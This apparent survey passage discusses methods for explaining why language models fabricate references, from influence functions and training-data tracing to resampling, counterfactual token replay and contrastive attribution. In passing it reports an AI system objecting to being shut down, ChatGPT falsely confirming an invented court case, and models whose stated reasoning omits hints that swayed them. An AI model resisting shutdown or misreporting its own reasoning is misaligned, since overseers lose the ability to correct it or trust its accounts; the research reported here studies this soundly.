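Influence functions estimate how an output's probability would change if one training document counted for slightly more. Statisticians developed them in the 1970s, and the calculation goes as follows:

1. Training looks for parameters θ that minimize the average loss over N documents. A document's loss, L(z, θ), is low when the model gives its text a high probability.
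2. Give one document, z, a little extra weight. The best parameters then start to shift at a rate of −H⁻¹∇L(z, θ). The gradient ∇L describes how the document's loss changes with each parameter. H is the Hessian of the average loss, which measures how strongly the training data as a whole resist a shift.
3. Let f be the log probability of the reference after the user's request. Combining its gradient with the shift gives

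influence of z = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ).

4. Divide by N to estimate the effect of adding one more copy of the document. Reverse the sign to estimate the effect of removing it.

Suppose a model has one parameter and 1,000 training documents, and H is 4. Raising the parameter lowers the document's loss at a rate of 2 and raises the log probability of the reference at a rate of 3. The document's influence is then −3 × ¼ × (−2) = 1.5. A second copy of the document would raise the log probability by about 1.5/1,000 = 0.0015, making the reference about 0.15% more likely.

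Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, were the first to apply the method to models with up to 52 billion parameters. The Hessian of the largest model has about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries, far too many to compute, so the researchers used only some of the parameters, treated each layer separately, and approximated each layer's part of the Hessian with two much smaller matrices. They also searched only a fraction of the training data.

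The formula also assumes that training has reached a single best set of parameters, which is not true of large models. Grosse and colleagues therefore interpret the result as an estimate of how the finished model would change if one pushed it to predict the document better while keeping its parameters and other predictions close to what they were. As *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) also points out, this does not directly predict what would happen if one retrained the model without the document.

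Grosse and colleagues found that influence was usually spread over many documents, so typical outputs did not come from memorizing a few of them. In the larger models, influential documents often shared a theme with the output but few of its words. In one example, an AI assistant objected to being shut down. For the largest model, one of the passages with the most influence on that answer was a science fiction scene about a computer called Hal.

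A training passage had almost no influence unless phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the answer. References normally give the authors before the title. If this finding applies to references, a bibliography entry for a Lindqvist paper on naps would help a model continue from the name to the title, but would do little to help it produce the name when asked about naps.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, found that influence functions performed poorly on most of their tasks. They attribute this to the method's approximations, to uncertain convergence and, more fundamentally, to the fact that a change in a model's parameters does not always correspond to a change in its behavior.

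### Influential documents often do not state the fact

Fact tracing is the search for the training documents behind a factual answer. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) searches a complete training set of 365 million passages, using a model with eight billion parameters. Its method, TrackStar, compresses each passage's gradient to 65,536 numbers, scales it so that passages with large gradients do not dominate, and compares the result with the gradient for the answer. The stored gradients take up 87 terabytes.

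They tested TrackStar on 5,415 facts, such as the country in which a college is located, and measured two things. One was whether any of the ten top-ranked passages stated the fact. The other was how much the probability of the right answer rose after one more training step on a retrieved passage. They compared TrackStar with BM25 and with Gecko, which searches for passages with a similar meaning:

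| Method | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | Average rise in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5% | 0.83% |
| Gecko | 82.6% | 0.54% |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11% |

Ordinary text search was much better at finding passages that stated the fact, but TrackStar's passages had a larger effect on the model. In a separate test on Wikipedia sentences, those labelled as stating the fact raised the probability by 0.52%, while the sentences TrackStar chose raised it by 0.90%.

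The extra training step measures how a passage would change the finished model, which may differ from how it changed the model during training. If the model learned a fact early on, another passage stating that fact may have little further effect. Chang and colleagues suggest this as one reason TrackStar found fewer supporting passages for the most common facts.

*DATE-LM* (2025) criticizes earlier fact-tracing tests because the supporting documents share so many words with the questions that BM25 has an unfair advantage. Newer tests try to prevent this. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) trains a model on made-up facts and adds irrelevant documents that resemble the test questions. In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier use 3,537 invented encyclopedia articles to test whether a method can find the document that supports an answer.

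Chang and colleagues also traced answers to 1,592 questions that the model got wrong. Only 7.1% of the retrieved passages stated the wrong answer, and many of those answers were acceptable. For example, the model said that Ricky Gervais works as an actor when the expected answer was comedian. Far more passages only partly matched the question or the answer, which suggests that the model was often guessing from partial information.

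Such guesses can also be right. The model correctly gave Addis Ababa as the place where a man called Alemayehu Shumye died, but the top passage was about a different Alemayehu, a political scientist in California. The model may have guessed the city from the first name. It could have produced "Lindqvist" in a similar way, for instance from an association between Scandinavian surnames and sleep research.

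### Retraining without the evidence

A more direct test is to remove the supporting documents and train the model again. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, did this with small models trained on Wikipedia. For each fact the model had learned, they removed every sentence they could find that mentioned both names in the fact, such as Warsaw and Poland. They also removed sentences that mentioned only one of the names, unless that name was very common.

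The original model correctly answered roughly 660 of the 3,221 facts tested. The retrained model got 261 of those wrong but still got about 400 right, although it was trained without the sentences the search had found for those facts. The search probably missed some sentences that used other names for the same things. Even so, a model can apparently give a correct answer without a supporting document in its training data, so the lack of one does not prove that an answer is fabricated.

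Sindlinger and colleagues checked whether influence functions could find the removed sentences for the 261 facts that depended on them. They compared each sentence's influence on the true statement with its influence on a false one. With the best method, at most 26% of the ten top-ranked sentences mentioned both halves of the fact.

Sindlinger and colleagues also looked at which sentences most influenced the true statement alone. Of the sentences found with one widely used method, 66% mentioned only one half of the fact and 19% mentioned both. About 22% were fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." They think that scaling the gradients exaggerates the importance of very short texts. Bibliographies consist of similar fragments, so the same distortion could make individual references look more influential than they are.

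### Tracing hallucinations

Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025), in *HALoGEN*, searched training data for the origins of hallucinations and sorted them into three types:

- **Type A:** the correct fact is in the training data, but the model still got it wrong.
- **Type B:** the false statement is in the training data, or a true one appears there in a context that changes its meaning.
- **Type C:** neither is there, so the model overgeneralized.

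The results depended on the subject. When models invented software packages, the names were often in the data, as with 28 of OLMo's 73 invented packages and 21 of Llama-3-70B's 29. Some were names of files within somebody's own project, or of real packages no longer in use. Others, such as "container" and "my_class", were so generic that they would turn up in almost any large collection of code.

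The two names in an invented meeting between historical figures rarely appeared in the same training document, so the model had probably not copied a story about the meeting. When models named the wrong university for a US senator, the right one was often in the training data.

Ravichander and colleagues also asked for references supporting false claims, such as the claim that chloroquine cures coronavirus. OLMo answered 95% of these requests, and 75% of the titles it gave could not be verified. Their case studies of training data did not include these references. Most would probably resemble the invented meetings, since the references combine real parts that never appeared together. A model could also copy a fabrication from a published paper, but Topaz and colleagues found that models rarely reproduced the fabrications they tested.

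Sorting errors by what the training data contain doesn't show what caused them. A false package name may be in the data without having influenced the model. Ravichander and colleagues leave causal tests to future work.

Sun, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate*, connect the words of a prompt to patterns in the training data. They give a model many varied prompts containing some of the original words, and count how often the same false output appears. The strength of an association is

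Ψ = log [P(output | words in the prompt) / P(output)].

If "Lindqvist" appeared in 2% of all answers but in 16% of answers to prompts containing "naps", the ratio would be 8 and Ψ would be about 2.1. One can then check whether the two words also appear together unusually often in the training data.

In one example, Sun and colleagues asked OLMo to name a successful singer born in New York whose name starts with "El". Elvis Crespo would have been correct, but the model tended to answer Elton John, who was born in England. This error became more likely when the prompt added that the singer had never watched *The Lion King*, presumably because Elton John wrote songs for the film. The researchers traced such associations to OLMo's training data and report that their method found more of the words responsible for hallucinations than standard attribution methods did.

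Searching the training data could help explain why a model produced a particular name in a fabricated reference. Varying the prompt tests whether its words affect the output, but finding the same words together in the training data shows only a correlation. To establish that the documents containing them caused the association, researchers would have to retrain the model without those documents.

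Text the model wrote itself may also reinforce some hallucinations. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (2026) reports that models generally scored higher on tests of their own hallucinations after producing them during later training. A search limited to the original training documents would miss this model-written text.

### When the training data are closed

Most developers of leading models do not publish their training data. *Detecting Contaminated Code-Generation Prompt Batches via Influence Functions* (2026) reports that the data usually remain undisclosed even when developers release a model's weights. Ravichander and colleagues had to use public collections of web text in place of the data behind the Llama and GPT models. A phrase missing from those collections could still be in the real data.

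Citation counts are another substitute, since models have probably seen more mentions of highly cited papers. Zhong and colleagues predicted a paper's citation count from Qwen3-32B's activations just before the model named the paper's authors. Their predictions explained 61.5% of the variation in citations (on a logarithmic scale), compared with 13% for predictions from the title's text alone. This method could help outsiders judge how familiar a model is with a paper, but it can't identify the documents the model learned from.

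Liu and colleagues note that any company with a model's full training data could use OLMoTrace on it. OpenAI could therefore search GPT-4.1's training data for the names and phrases in the reference that the model gave Niimi. Niimi, who didn't have access to that data, could only look for them in published papers.

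## Questioning the model: repeated answers, altered runs and its own account

Someone who can't search a model's training data or read its activations can still ask it more questions. Repeating or changing a request shows what else the model could have written. Asking the model to explain a reference produces more generated text, which may have little to do with how it wrote the reference.

### Asking for the authors again

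Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, borrowed an idea from detectives, who interview witnesses separately and compare their stories. If a model has learned about a real paper, it should name the same authors each time. For an invented paper, the names should vary. They tested this on six models:

1. They picked 200 computer science topics at random and asked each model for five titles per topic, or 1,000 titles per model.
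2. They searched the web for each exact title and counted it as hallucinated if nothing came up. Four experts checked 100 of GPT-4's titles, and each agreed with at least 99 of the labels.
3. In three separate sessions, they asked the model who wrote the work.
4. They asked the same model to rate how much each pair of author lists overlapped, from 0 to 100%, and averaged the ratings.

The sessions have to be separate because once the model has generated a name, it is likely to repeat it. For comparison, Agrawal and colleagues also asked directly whether each title existed. They asked ten times with each of three wordings and used the share of "yes" answers as the score.

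These models, now old, invented between 46.8% (GPT-4) and 76.7% (Llama 2 13B) of the titles. For GPT-4, the author question separated real titles from invented ones with an AUC of 0.878, slightly below the best direct question's 0.887. The author question did better than the direct ones for ChatGPT and the largest Llama model. Neither approach worked well for GPT-3 or the two smaller Llama models.

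Some invented titles passed the test because they resembled famous works. GPT-4 made up a book called "Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making". In all three sessions it credited the book to Hillier and Lieberman, who wrote the real "Introduction to Operations Research". A real paper can also fail the test if the model can't recall its authors. This must be common for obscure work, since Zhong and colleagues found that models can seldom say correctly who wrote a rarely cited paper.

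Agrawal and colleagues conclude that hallucination is partly a problem of how models generate text, because the models already contain information that could reduce it. This is plausible because, if the names vary between runs, the model must have spread its probability over several names before it wrote any. It is less clear whether the model can use that information to decline to answer, although some models have internal signals of not knowing an answer.

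### Five answers about the nap paper

Suppose somebody gives a model only the title of the nap paper and asks for its authors in five separate sessions:

| Session | Authors |
|---|---|
| 1 | Lindqvist, M., and Oyelaran, T. |
| 2 | M. Lindqvist and T. Oyelaran |
| 3 | Lindqvist and Brandt |
| 4 | Okafor and Hale |
| 5 | Hale and Moretti |

Five answers make ten pairs. One pair agrees completely, three share one of two names, and six share none. If sharing one name counts as 50%, the average overlap is (100 + 3 × 50)/10 = 25%, which suggests the paper is invented.

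Semantic entropy is a more general measure of the same kind. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models Using Semantic Entropy*, sample several answers and put two answers in the same group if each implies the other. They then calculate

H = −Σ p(g) log₂ p(g),

where p(g) is the probability of group g. The simplest way to estimate it is the share of answers in the group. Here the first two answers form one group and the others stand alone, so the shares are 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, and the entropy is 1.92 bits. The highest possible value for five answers is 2.32 bits.

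Grouping by meaning matters because a model can write the same names in many ways. If it listed a real paper's authors in five different formats, a measure based on exact wording would give 2.32 bits, as if the model were guessing, while semantic entropy would be zero. But semantic entropy counts the third answer as entirely different from the first, although both name Lindqvist, so average overlap suits author lists better.

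Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy detected wrong answers with an average AUC of about 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy based on wording. Farquhar and colleagues designed it to find arbitrary errors, which change from one run to the next. It can't detect an error that the model repeats every time, such as attributing the invented book to Hillier and Lieberman.

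The repeated answers also partly explain the names. Lindqvist appears in three of the five answers, so the model probably associates the surname with this title. Moretti appears only once, so if the original reference had named Moretti, the choice would have depended more on random sampling.

### Repetition in newer tests

Repetition still helped identify real references in 2026. When Naser ran each prompt three times, 28.6% of the references that a model gave only once matched a real work closely enough to count as confirmed, compared with 88.9% of those that appeared in at least two runs. The match rate also rose with agreement between models, from 16.5% for titles given by one model to 87.4% for titles given by two and 95.6% for titles given by three or more.

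Repetition is therefore useful for filtering references but unreliable as a final check. About one repeated reference in nine was still unconfirmed, and discarding every reference that appeared only once would also discard real papers, probably the less famous ones. Naser interprets the pattern as a difference between retrieving a stored reference and making one up. The counts are consistent with that interpretation, but also with a model that produces every reference in the same way and has learned some better than others.

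Naser also trained a classifier on the text of the references alone, using features such as the number of authors and the year. Its AUC was 0.876, or 0.834 on average when tested on references from a model left out of training. References labelled as hallucinated listed fewer authors than confirmed ones and contained "et al." less often (5% compared with 22%). But Naser labelled the references using a matching score that depended partly on their authors and year, so the classifier may have learned the matching rule as well as the features of fabricated references.

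Looking a paper up is the better way to find out whether it exists. Agrawal and colleagues say that publication indexes would be more accurate than their own method, and *Hallucination Detector* (2026) describes a tool that checks references against an index instead of asking the model. Asking a model the same question repeatedly is more useful for studying the model, or for checking facts that no index covers. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that a related method, SelfCheckGPT, worked well on sentences in biographies written by GPT-3. Kalai and colleagues tried the same principle on SimpleQA by having a model answer twice and abstain if its answers differed.

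### Finding the token where the outcome changed

Asking the same question again restarts the answer from the beginning. One can also restart it from the middle, to find out when the model became committed to a fabrication. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, developed a way to do this:

1. Let the model write one answer, and record the probabilities of the likeliest tokens at each position.
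2. At each position, keep the text so far and try each likely token in turn, here those with a probability of at least 5%.
3. From each of these tokens, let the model finish the answer 30 times.
4. Extract the outcome of each new text, such as its final answer, and weight the outcomes by probability. This gives a distribution of outcomes for every position.
5. Look for positions where the distribution changes abruptly.

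One question asked GPT-3.5 to name an American actress born on June 19, 1972. For the first part of the text, the most likely final answer was the correct one, Robin Tunney. Then the model wrote the token "Mia" instead of "Robin", and the likely answer shifted sharply to Mia Sara, who was born on that day in 1967. The model's final answer was already settled when it added a second falsehood, that Mia Sara had appeared in a certain film.

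Bigelow and colleagues analysed about 30 questions from each of seven tasks. The share of answers with at least one abrupt change ranged from 0% for a simple coin-flip puzzle to 63% for joining the last letters of names. Some changes occurred at tokens that seem unimportant, such as an opening parenthesis.

Thirty continuations per token is a small sample. If the true share of an outcome is 50%, the standard error is about 9 percentage points with 30 samples, 3.5 with 200 and 1.6 with 1,000. In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) repeated the analysis with up to 1,000 samples on two eight-billion-parameter models. Most of the variation from one token to the next disappeared, but a few sharp changes remained. Their results suggest that a text has a small number of real forks, and that many of the smaller jumps in earlier analyses were noise. They also developed a way to smooth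 small samples, which reduces the computation needed but gives no advantage at the largest forks.

The method could answer two questions about the nap reference. Suppose the possible outcomes are an invented reference, a real one and an abstention, with these made-up probabilities:

| Text written so far | Invented | Real | Declines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 55% | 25% | 20% |
| "Here is a relevant study:" | 68% | 31% | 1% |
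| The same, then "Lindqvist" | 98% | 2% | 0% |

The opening words nearly rule out an abstention, so they help to explain why the model gave a reference at all. They barely change how likely that reference is to be invented rather than real, which shifts only when the model writes the surname. The year, journal and DOI are also false, but the model writes them too late to affect either outcome.

Users want to know what else the model could have written and when those alternatives disappeared, which resampling measures directly. A single attribution score can't show this because it divides up the probability of the text the model happened to write. Resampling also lets researchers define an outcome as "invented", a property that no individual token has.

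The method would be harder to apply to references than to the multiple-choice questions in *Forking Fast*. With 60 tokens, two alternatives per token and 30 continuations of each alternative, there would be 3,600 texts to check against a database. The 5% threshold is also a problem because the probability at the first surname may be spread over hundreds of names, none of which reaches 5%. The method would then try few alternatives or none at the point where the reference becomes false.

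### Replaying the same random draws

When a user changes a request and runs the model again, the random draws that select the tokens also change, so either change could explain a difference between the answers. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, keep the draws fixed using a known procedure called the Gumbel-max trick. For every token in the vocabulary, the computer draws a random number from the Gumbel distribution, which is shaped like a lopsided bell, and adds it to the logarithm of the token's probability. It then writes the token with the highest sum. This selects each token exactly as often as its probability requires, and the computer can save the draws and reuse them when the request changes.

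Suppose the model's answer can begin only with "Lindqvist" or with "I", as in "I don't know of such a study". Their probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4. The user then adds "say so if you don't know", which changes both to 0.5. With natural logarithms and the same draws, the sums are:

| First token | Random draw | Original request | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Lindqvist" | 0.30 | −0.51 + 0.30 = −0.21 | −0.69 + 0.30 = −0.39 |
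| "I" | 0.50 | −0.92 + 0.50 = −0.42 | −0.69 + 0.50 = −0.19 |

The model originally writes "Lindqvist", but when the run is replayed with the instruction, it writes "I". The instruction would therefore have prevented the fabricated reference the user actually received. Running the model afresh many times would show the instruction's effect on the model's general behavior, which is to lower the share of answers starting with "Lindqvist" from 60% to 50%.

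Chatzi and colleagues tested this on two models with eight billion parameters. They replaced one token in each answer and regenerated the rest. The new text stayed closer to the original when they reused the saved draws than when they used fresh ones. Even so, small changes could have large effects. In one story, Captain Lyra finds a treasure and ends up alone. When they changed only the name to Maeve, the replayed story began identically, but the captain used a wish to bring back a lost love and the ending was happy.

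Usually nobody has saved the random draws that produced a text. In *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) showed how to sample draws that could have produced an existing text, given the model's probabilities. They used these draws to study changes to the model itself. When they edited GPT2-XL to move the Louvre from Paris to Rome and replayed the draws, the sentences also changed in other ways. In one, the museum's founder changed from a Bernard le Gendre to Pope Hadrian, and the founding date from 1308 to 1108. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) applies draws recovered this way to changed prompts, to rewrite students' work for a different target score.

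In another of Ravfogel and colleagues' examples, the original model gave a false description of a man called Richard Joseph Grosh, and the version trained to follow instructions gave a different false description. Replaying the nap request might likewise replace Lindqvist with another invented author, which would help explain why the model produced that name but not why it fabricated an author at all.

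Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, raises the serious objection that a model's probabilities do not determine what would have happened in a particular run. That also depends on how the computer turns the probabilities into a choice. Suppose it instead throws a dart at a line, and "Lindqvist" occupies the first 0.6 of the line. A dart that lands at 0.3 still hits "Lindqvist" if the instruction shortens that piece to 0.5. The probabilities are the same as in the table, but here the instruction does not change the result.

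Replay also favors the original text, because it always raises the probability of the token observed in the original run (*Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, 2025). In the example, suppose we know only that the model wrote "Lindqvist" and we sample draws consistent with that. "Lindqvist" then survives the added instruction in 0.5/0.6, or 83%, of replays, compared with 50% of fresh runs. Beckers argues that this bias is unhelpful for explanations, which usually look for a small change to the prompt that leads to a very different output, and recommends running the model again on the changed prompt instead.

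For most questions about fabricated references, fresh runs are the better choice. They work on any model and show whether an instruction makes fabrication less likely. Replay is worth doing when the system actually selected tokens in this way and saved its draws. Even then, each draw is tied to a position in the text, so if the new answer adds a word, the draws after it no longer line up with the same parts of the reference.

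### Asking the model why

The easiest way to investigate a reference is to ask the model where it came from. In 2023, two New York lawyers submitted a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and it answered that it was and that legal databases such as Westlaw and LexisNexis contained it.

Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, uses this episode to argue that such answers are not explanations. When a user asks a model to explain its output, the model runs again and predicts one token after another, just as it did to write the output. An explanation of how the model produced the output would have to draw on the training data, weights or activations involved. If the model has no access to this information when it writes the explanation, the explanation can't reflect it. Asking for an answer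 and an explanation in one prompt doesn't help, because the model writes both the same way.

Sarkar calls these texts "exoplanations" because they come from outside the process they claim to describe. They can still help a user think critically about an answer, and Sarkar suggests that systems label them accordingly.

The first step is correct, but a language model has partial access to the process that produced the reference. As it writes, its attention mechanism can use the activations from earlier tokens in the conversation, including those from the reference itself. Only experiments can show whether the model uses the information they hold about that process. The activations don't contain a list of the training documents that linked Lindqvist to sleep research, or a record of the random draw that selected the name.

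When Agrawal and colleagues repeatedly asked GPT-4 in new sessions whether titles it had generated were real, its yes-or-no answers were right far more often than chance. Such answers can therefore help show whether a reference is real, but a single confident "yes" in the same conversation, which is what the lawyer had, is much weaker evidence. Even a correct "no" would not explain why the model made the case up.

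### Hidden cues and stated reasons

Researchers can test a model's account of its answer by adding a cue to the prompt, checking that the cue changed the answer, and then looking for the cue in the model's stated reasons. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) reports such tests on GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. In one version, the researchers arranged the example questions in the prompt so that the right option was always "A". Cues of this kind lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points. The models gave plausible reasoning for the wrong answers, but only one of the 426 such explanations the researchers read mentioned the cue.

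Reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, do better but still leave out much of what influenced them. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic's researchers added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favored one option. When the models switched to the hinted answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time.

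In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2026) combined this kind of test with resampling. They found that an unmentioned hint can slightly influence the reasoning at many points. The influence adds up and persists in the text even after the hint is gone. A reader might therefore find no sentence where the stated reasoning goes wrong, even though the hint changed the answer.

The hint experiments show that a model's account of its reasoning is often incomplete, but the stated steps can still affect the answer. In the actress example, the false first step clearly determined it. Written reasoning is part of the generated prefix, so it can influence what follows even when it omits some of the causes. This is an advantage over an explanation that the user requests afterwards, which comes too late to have influenced the reference.

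A model's explanation of how it reached an answer can describe a process that did not take place. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One set of features estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out its last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it described the method taught in school, adding the ones and carrying the 1. It had probably learned to add and to explain addition from different kinds of experience.

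Some evidence suggests that models can sometimes report on their own activations. In Anthropic's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Lindsey inserted the activation pattern for a concept into a model and asked whether it noticed an unusual thought. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the best models tested, detected and named the concept about 20% of the time under the best conditions. Because the model usually missed even a strong, artificial signal, its own account is a poor basis for explaining why it wrote a particular surname in a reference.

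Beckers describes another test that would suit references, in which one asks the model what it would have answered to a different prompt, then runs it on that prompt and compares its prediction with its actual answer. For the nap reference, one could ask whether the model would still have cited Lindqvist if the user had allowed it to decline. Beckers reports that models did rather poorly when researchers first tested their accounts this way, in 2025.

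### Citations added after the fact

A citation is also a kind of account of where a claim came from. In a system that retrieves documents, the cited document exists and may support the claim, but the model could have written the claim from memory and then picked a document that matched. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025) call this post-rationalization in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*.

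To test for it, they first let a model answer a question and cite its documents. They then inserted a statement from that answer into a document the model had not cited, and ran the model again. If the model now cited the altered document, it may have been matching text to an answer it would have given anyway. Up to 57% of citations were unfaithful on this test, even though a checker comparing each claim with its cited document would have found nothing wrong.

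The figure is best read as a sign that the problem is common. Once a document contains the statement, the model could actually use it in the second run, and the test can't fully rule this out. Abbas and colleagues avoided that difficulty by replacing facts throughout the passages. They found much lower rates, but they used different models and counted a different outcome, since they were testing where a model's claims come from rather than how it chooses its citations, as Wallat and colleagues did.

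In closed-book generation, the model has no documents to choose from. Suppose it writes "Napping after lunch helps adults remember new vocabulary" and then cites an invented paper by Lindqvist and Oyelaran. The model had already written the claim when it began the reference, so the claim could influence the paper's title, but the written reference could not influence the claim. If the model had written the reference first, the invented paper could have shaped the claim, and the model might have gone on to report findings from a study that nobody carried out.

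## What would count as an explanation of generated text

The methods described so far give different answers to "Why did the model write this reference?", partly because the question has several meanings. A user might want to know why the model gave a reference instead of declining, why it generated this title, why the reference is false, or why language models invent references at all.

### Why this rather than that

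The philosopher Peter Lipton argued in *Contrastive Explanation* (1990) that people who ask why something happened often want to know why it happened rather than something else. In his example, a three-year-old threw his food on the floor and, when Lipton asked why, said he was full. That explains why the boy threw the food rather than eating it, but Lipton wanted to know why he threw it rather than leaving it on his plate.

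Lipton calls the alternative the foil. He argues that a contrastive explanation must name a cause of what happened that has no counterpart in the case of the foil. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a 2019 review of research in philosophy and psychology, Tim Miller adds that people often leave the foil unstated and expect one or two causes, not a complete list.

The questions about the nap reference have different foils:

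| Question | Foil |
|---|---|
| Why did the model give a reference? | "I don't know of such a study" |
| Why this title? | Another title on naps and vocabulary |
| Why a false reference? | A reference to a real paper |
| Why do models invent references at all? | A model that does not |

An explanation that answers one question about generated text may not help answer another. Suppose a model gave a false reference because the request contained the word "study". The word explains why the model gave a reference but not why the reference is false, since the model could have cited a real paper in response to the same request. Even a detailed explanation of a single output cannot show why models in general invent references, because that requires comparing models, topics or ways of training.

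### Contrastive scores

*Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) applied this idea to feature attribution. In one example, GPT-2 continues the prompt "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". Ordinary attribution gives most of the credit to "from", because the next word has to be a verb ending in "-ing". But "crying" and "walking" would also fit. When Yin and Neubig asked why the model predicted "barking" instead of "crying", the credit went to "dog", and when they replaced "crying" with "walking" in the question, it went to "stop".

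Their method scores each input word twice, once for the token the model predicted and once for the foil, and subtracts. For erasure, the formula is

S(xᵢ) = [q(target | x) − q(target | x without xᵢ)] − [q(foil | x) − q(foil | x without xᵢ)],

where q is the model's output for a token, such as its logit. The table gives made-up logits for the first token of an answer to the nap request:

| Request | "Lindqvist" | "Moretti" | "I" |
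|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 5.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Without "study" | 3.0 | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| Without "naps" | 3.5 | 3.0 | 4.0 |

Ordinary erasure gives "study" a score of 2 and "naps" a score of 1.5 for the output "Lindqvist". If the foil is "I", as in "I don't know of such a study", the scores are 3 and 1.5. If the foil is "Moretti", they are 0 and 1.5. In this example, "study" helps explain why the model gave a reference, but not why it named Lindqvist instead of Moretti.

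Yin and Neubig tested the method on 12 kinds of grammatical choice where they knew which earlier word should matter. For example, the word "teenagers" should determine whether the model writes "themselves" or "herself". Contrastive scores generally identified the right word better than ordinary scores, which did not always beat random ones.

They also asked ten graduate students in machine learning to guess which of two tokens GPT-2 had given the higher probability. The students were right 61.4% of the time with no explanation, 63.1% or 64.0% with ordinary scores, and 64.6% or 65.6% with contrastive ones. The improvement over ordinary scores was statistically significant but small. When GPT-2 had given the wrong token the higher probability, the students' best result was 52.3%, barely better than chance. This is discouraging for explaining fabricated references, which are also errors.

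The method suits the question of why the model gave a reference rather than refusing, because a single token can separate an answer from a refusal. It can also compare one surname with another. If thousands of surnames are possible, one could group them, as Yin and Neubig did with foils. They computed explanations for up to 10,000 foils and found that similar foils depended on similar context.

The method cannot directly explain why the reference is false, because no token stands for "a real paper". With the first author of a real paper as the foil, the scores would explain only the choice between two names. Resampling suits this question better, since one can sort the complete references it produces into real and invented ones.

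### Are new methods necessary?

Some explanation methods built for classifiers can be extended to generated text. Yin and Neubig adapted existing methods by subtracting the score of one possible next word from that of another, and ContextCite works similarly to LIME. Longo and colleagues concluded that generative models need completely new methods because existing ones have dealt mostly with classification and regression. This does not follow, since researchers may not have extended most of the old methods yet.

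Longo and colleagues also point to the size of generative models and to neurons that respond to several unrelated things, though a large classifier would present both obstacles too. They consider mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out a network's internal algorithms, a promising approach. The case for it is strongest where the cause is missing or lies in the weights, because attribution to the prompt cannot find such a cause.

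They also suggest combining attribution with other kinds of explanation, such as mechanistic interpretability, and taking the majority result. This could offset each method's weaknesses, but the majority result can still be wrong. Xie and Al-Moubayed found that attribution methods can agree fairly well with each other even when their scores are a poor guide to the measured effects.

It is also hard to decide what to explain. Schneider (2024), in *Explainable Generative AI (GenXAI)*, points out that a classifier's label is a single decision, while a generated text contains many. Refusing a loan is a choice between two options, or one bit. The nap reference in the earlier example had a probability of 6 in 100 million, or about 24 bits, as much information as the results of 24 coin tosses. Users might ask about the tone, format or content of any part of a generated text.

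Schneider considers it nearly impossible for a user to understand the reasons for every detail of a generated text, and describes two ways to choose which details to explain. Users could select the aspects that interest them, or software could select aspects to serve a goal, such as explaining the text's most surprising features or making the explanation as plausible as possible.

Automatic selection would work badly for fabricated references. Nothing about the nap reference looks surprising, so software that selects surprising features would probably skip it. Selecting for plausibility could produce a convincing account of a paper that does not exist. Letting users choose what gets explained is safer, but they are unlikely to ask about a reference unless they already suspect it.

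Some research uses "explanation" to mean evidence that a text is wrong. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), a survey, separates explanations based on a model's internal behavior from those based on outside evidence. *KEA Explain* (2025) takes the second approach, explaining a detected hallucination with facts that conflict with it. This is useful for correcting a false date, but it doesn't explain why the model wrote it. An invented paper may not conflict with any particular fact, since the only evidence against it is that searches find nothing.

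### One process for true and false text

The philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argued in 2024 that language models produce text that looks true without concern for whether it is. They call this text "bullshit", a term from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. In the passage quoted in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, Frankfurt explains that bullshit misrepresents what the speaker is doing and need not be false, unlike a lie, which misrepresents the facts or the speaker's beliefs about them.

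If this process produces both true and false references, the falsity may need no separate cause. A clock stopped at three is right at three and wrong at four, though nothing in the clock has changed. Similarly, the nap reference may be false only because no real paper happens to match it.

A language model writes real and invented references by largely the same procedure. An invented reference can still be explained, because the same procedure can give different results when it has different material to work with. A student who answers every exam question with whatever comes to mind gets right and wrong answers in the same way, but not having read a chapter can still explain a wrong answer.

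In the *GhostCite* experiment, GPT-5 repeated real titles across runs far more often than invented ones, which suggests that it had learned something about the real papers that it lacked for the invented ones. This is the kind of difference that Lipton says an explanation should cite.

Chance may still be part of the explanation for a single reference. If a model has a 31% chance of citing a real paper and a 68% chance of inventing one, the random draw can determine which it does. An explanation can then account for those probabilities, but nothing in the model explains why this run produced a fabrication.

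### Relying on a model without explaining its errors

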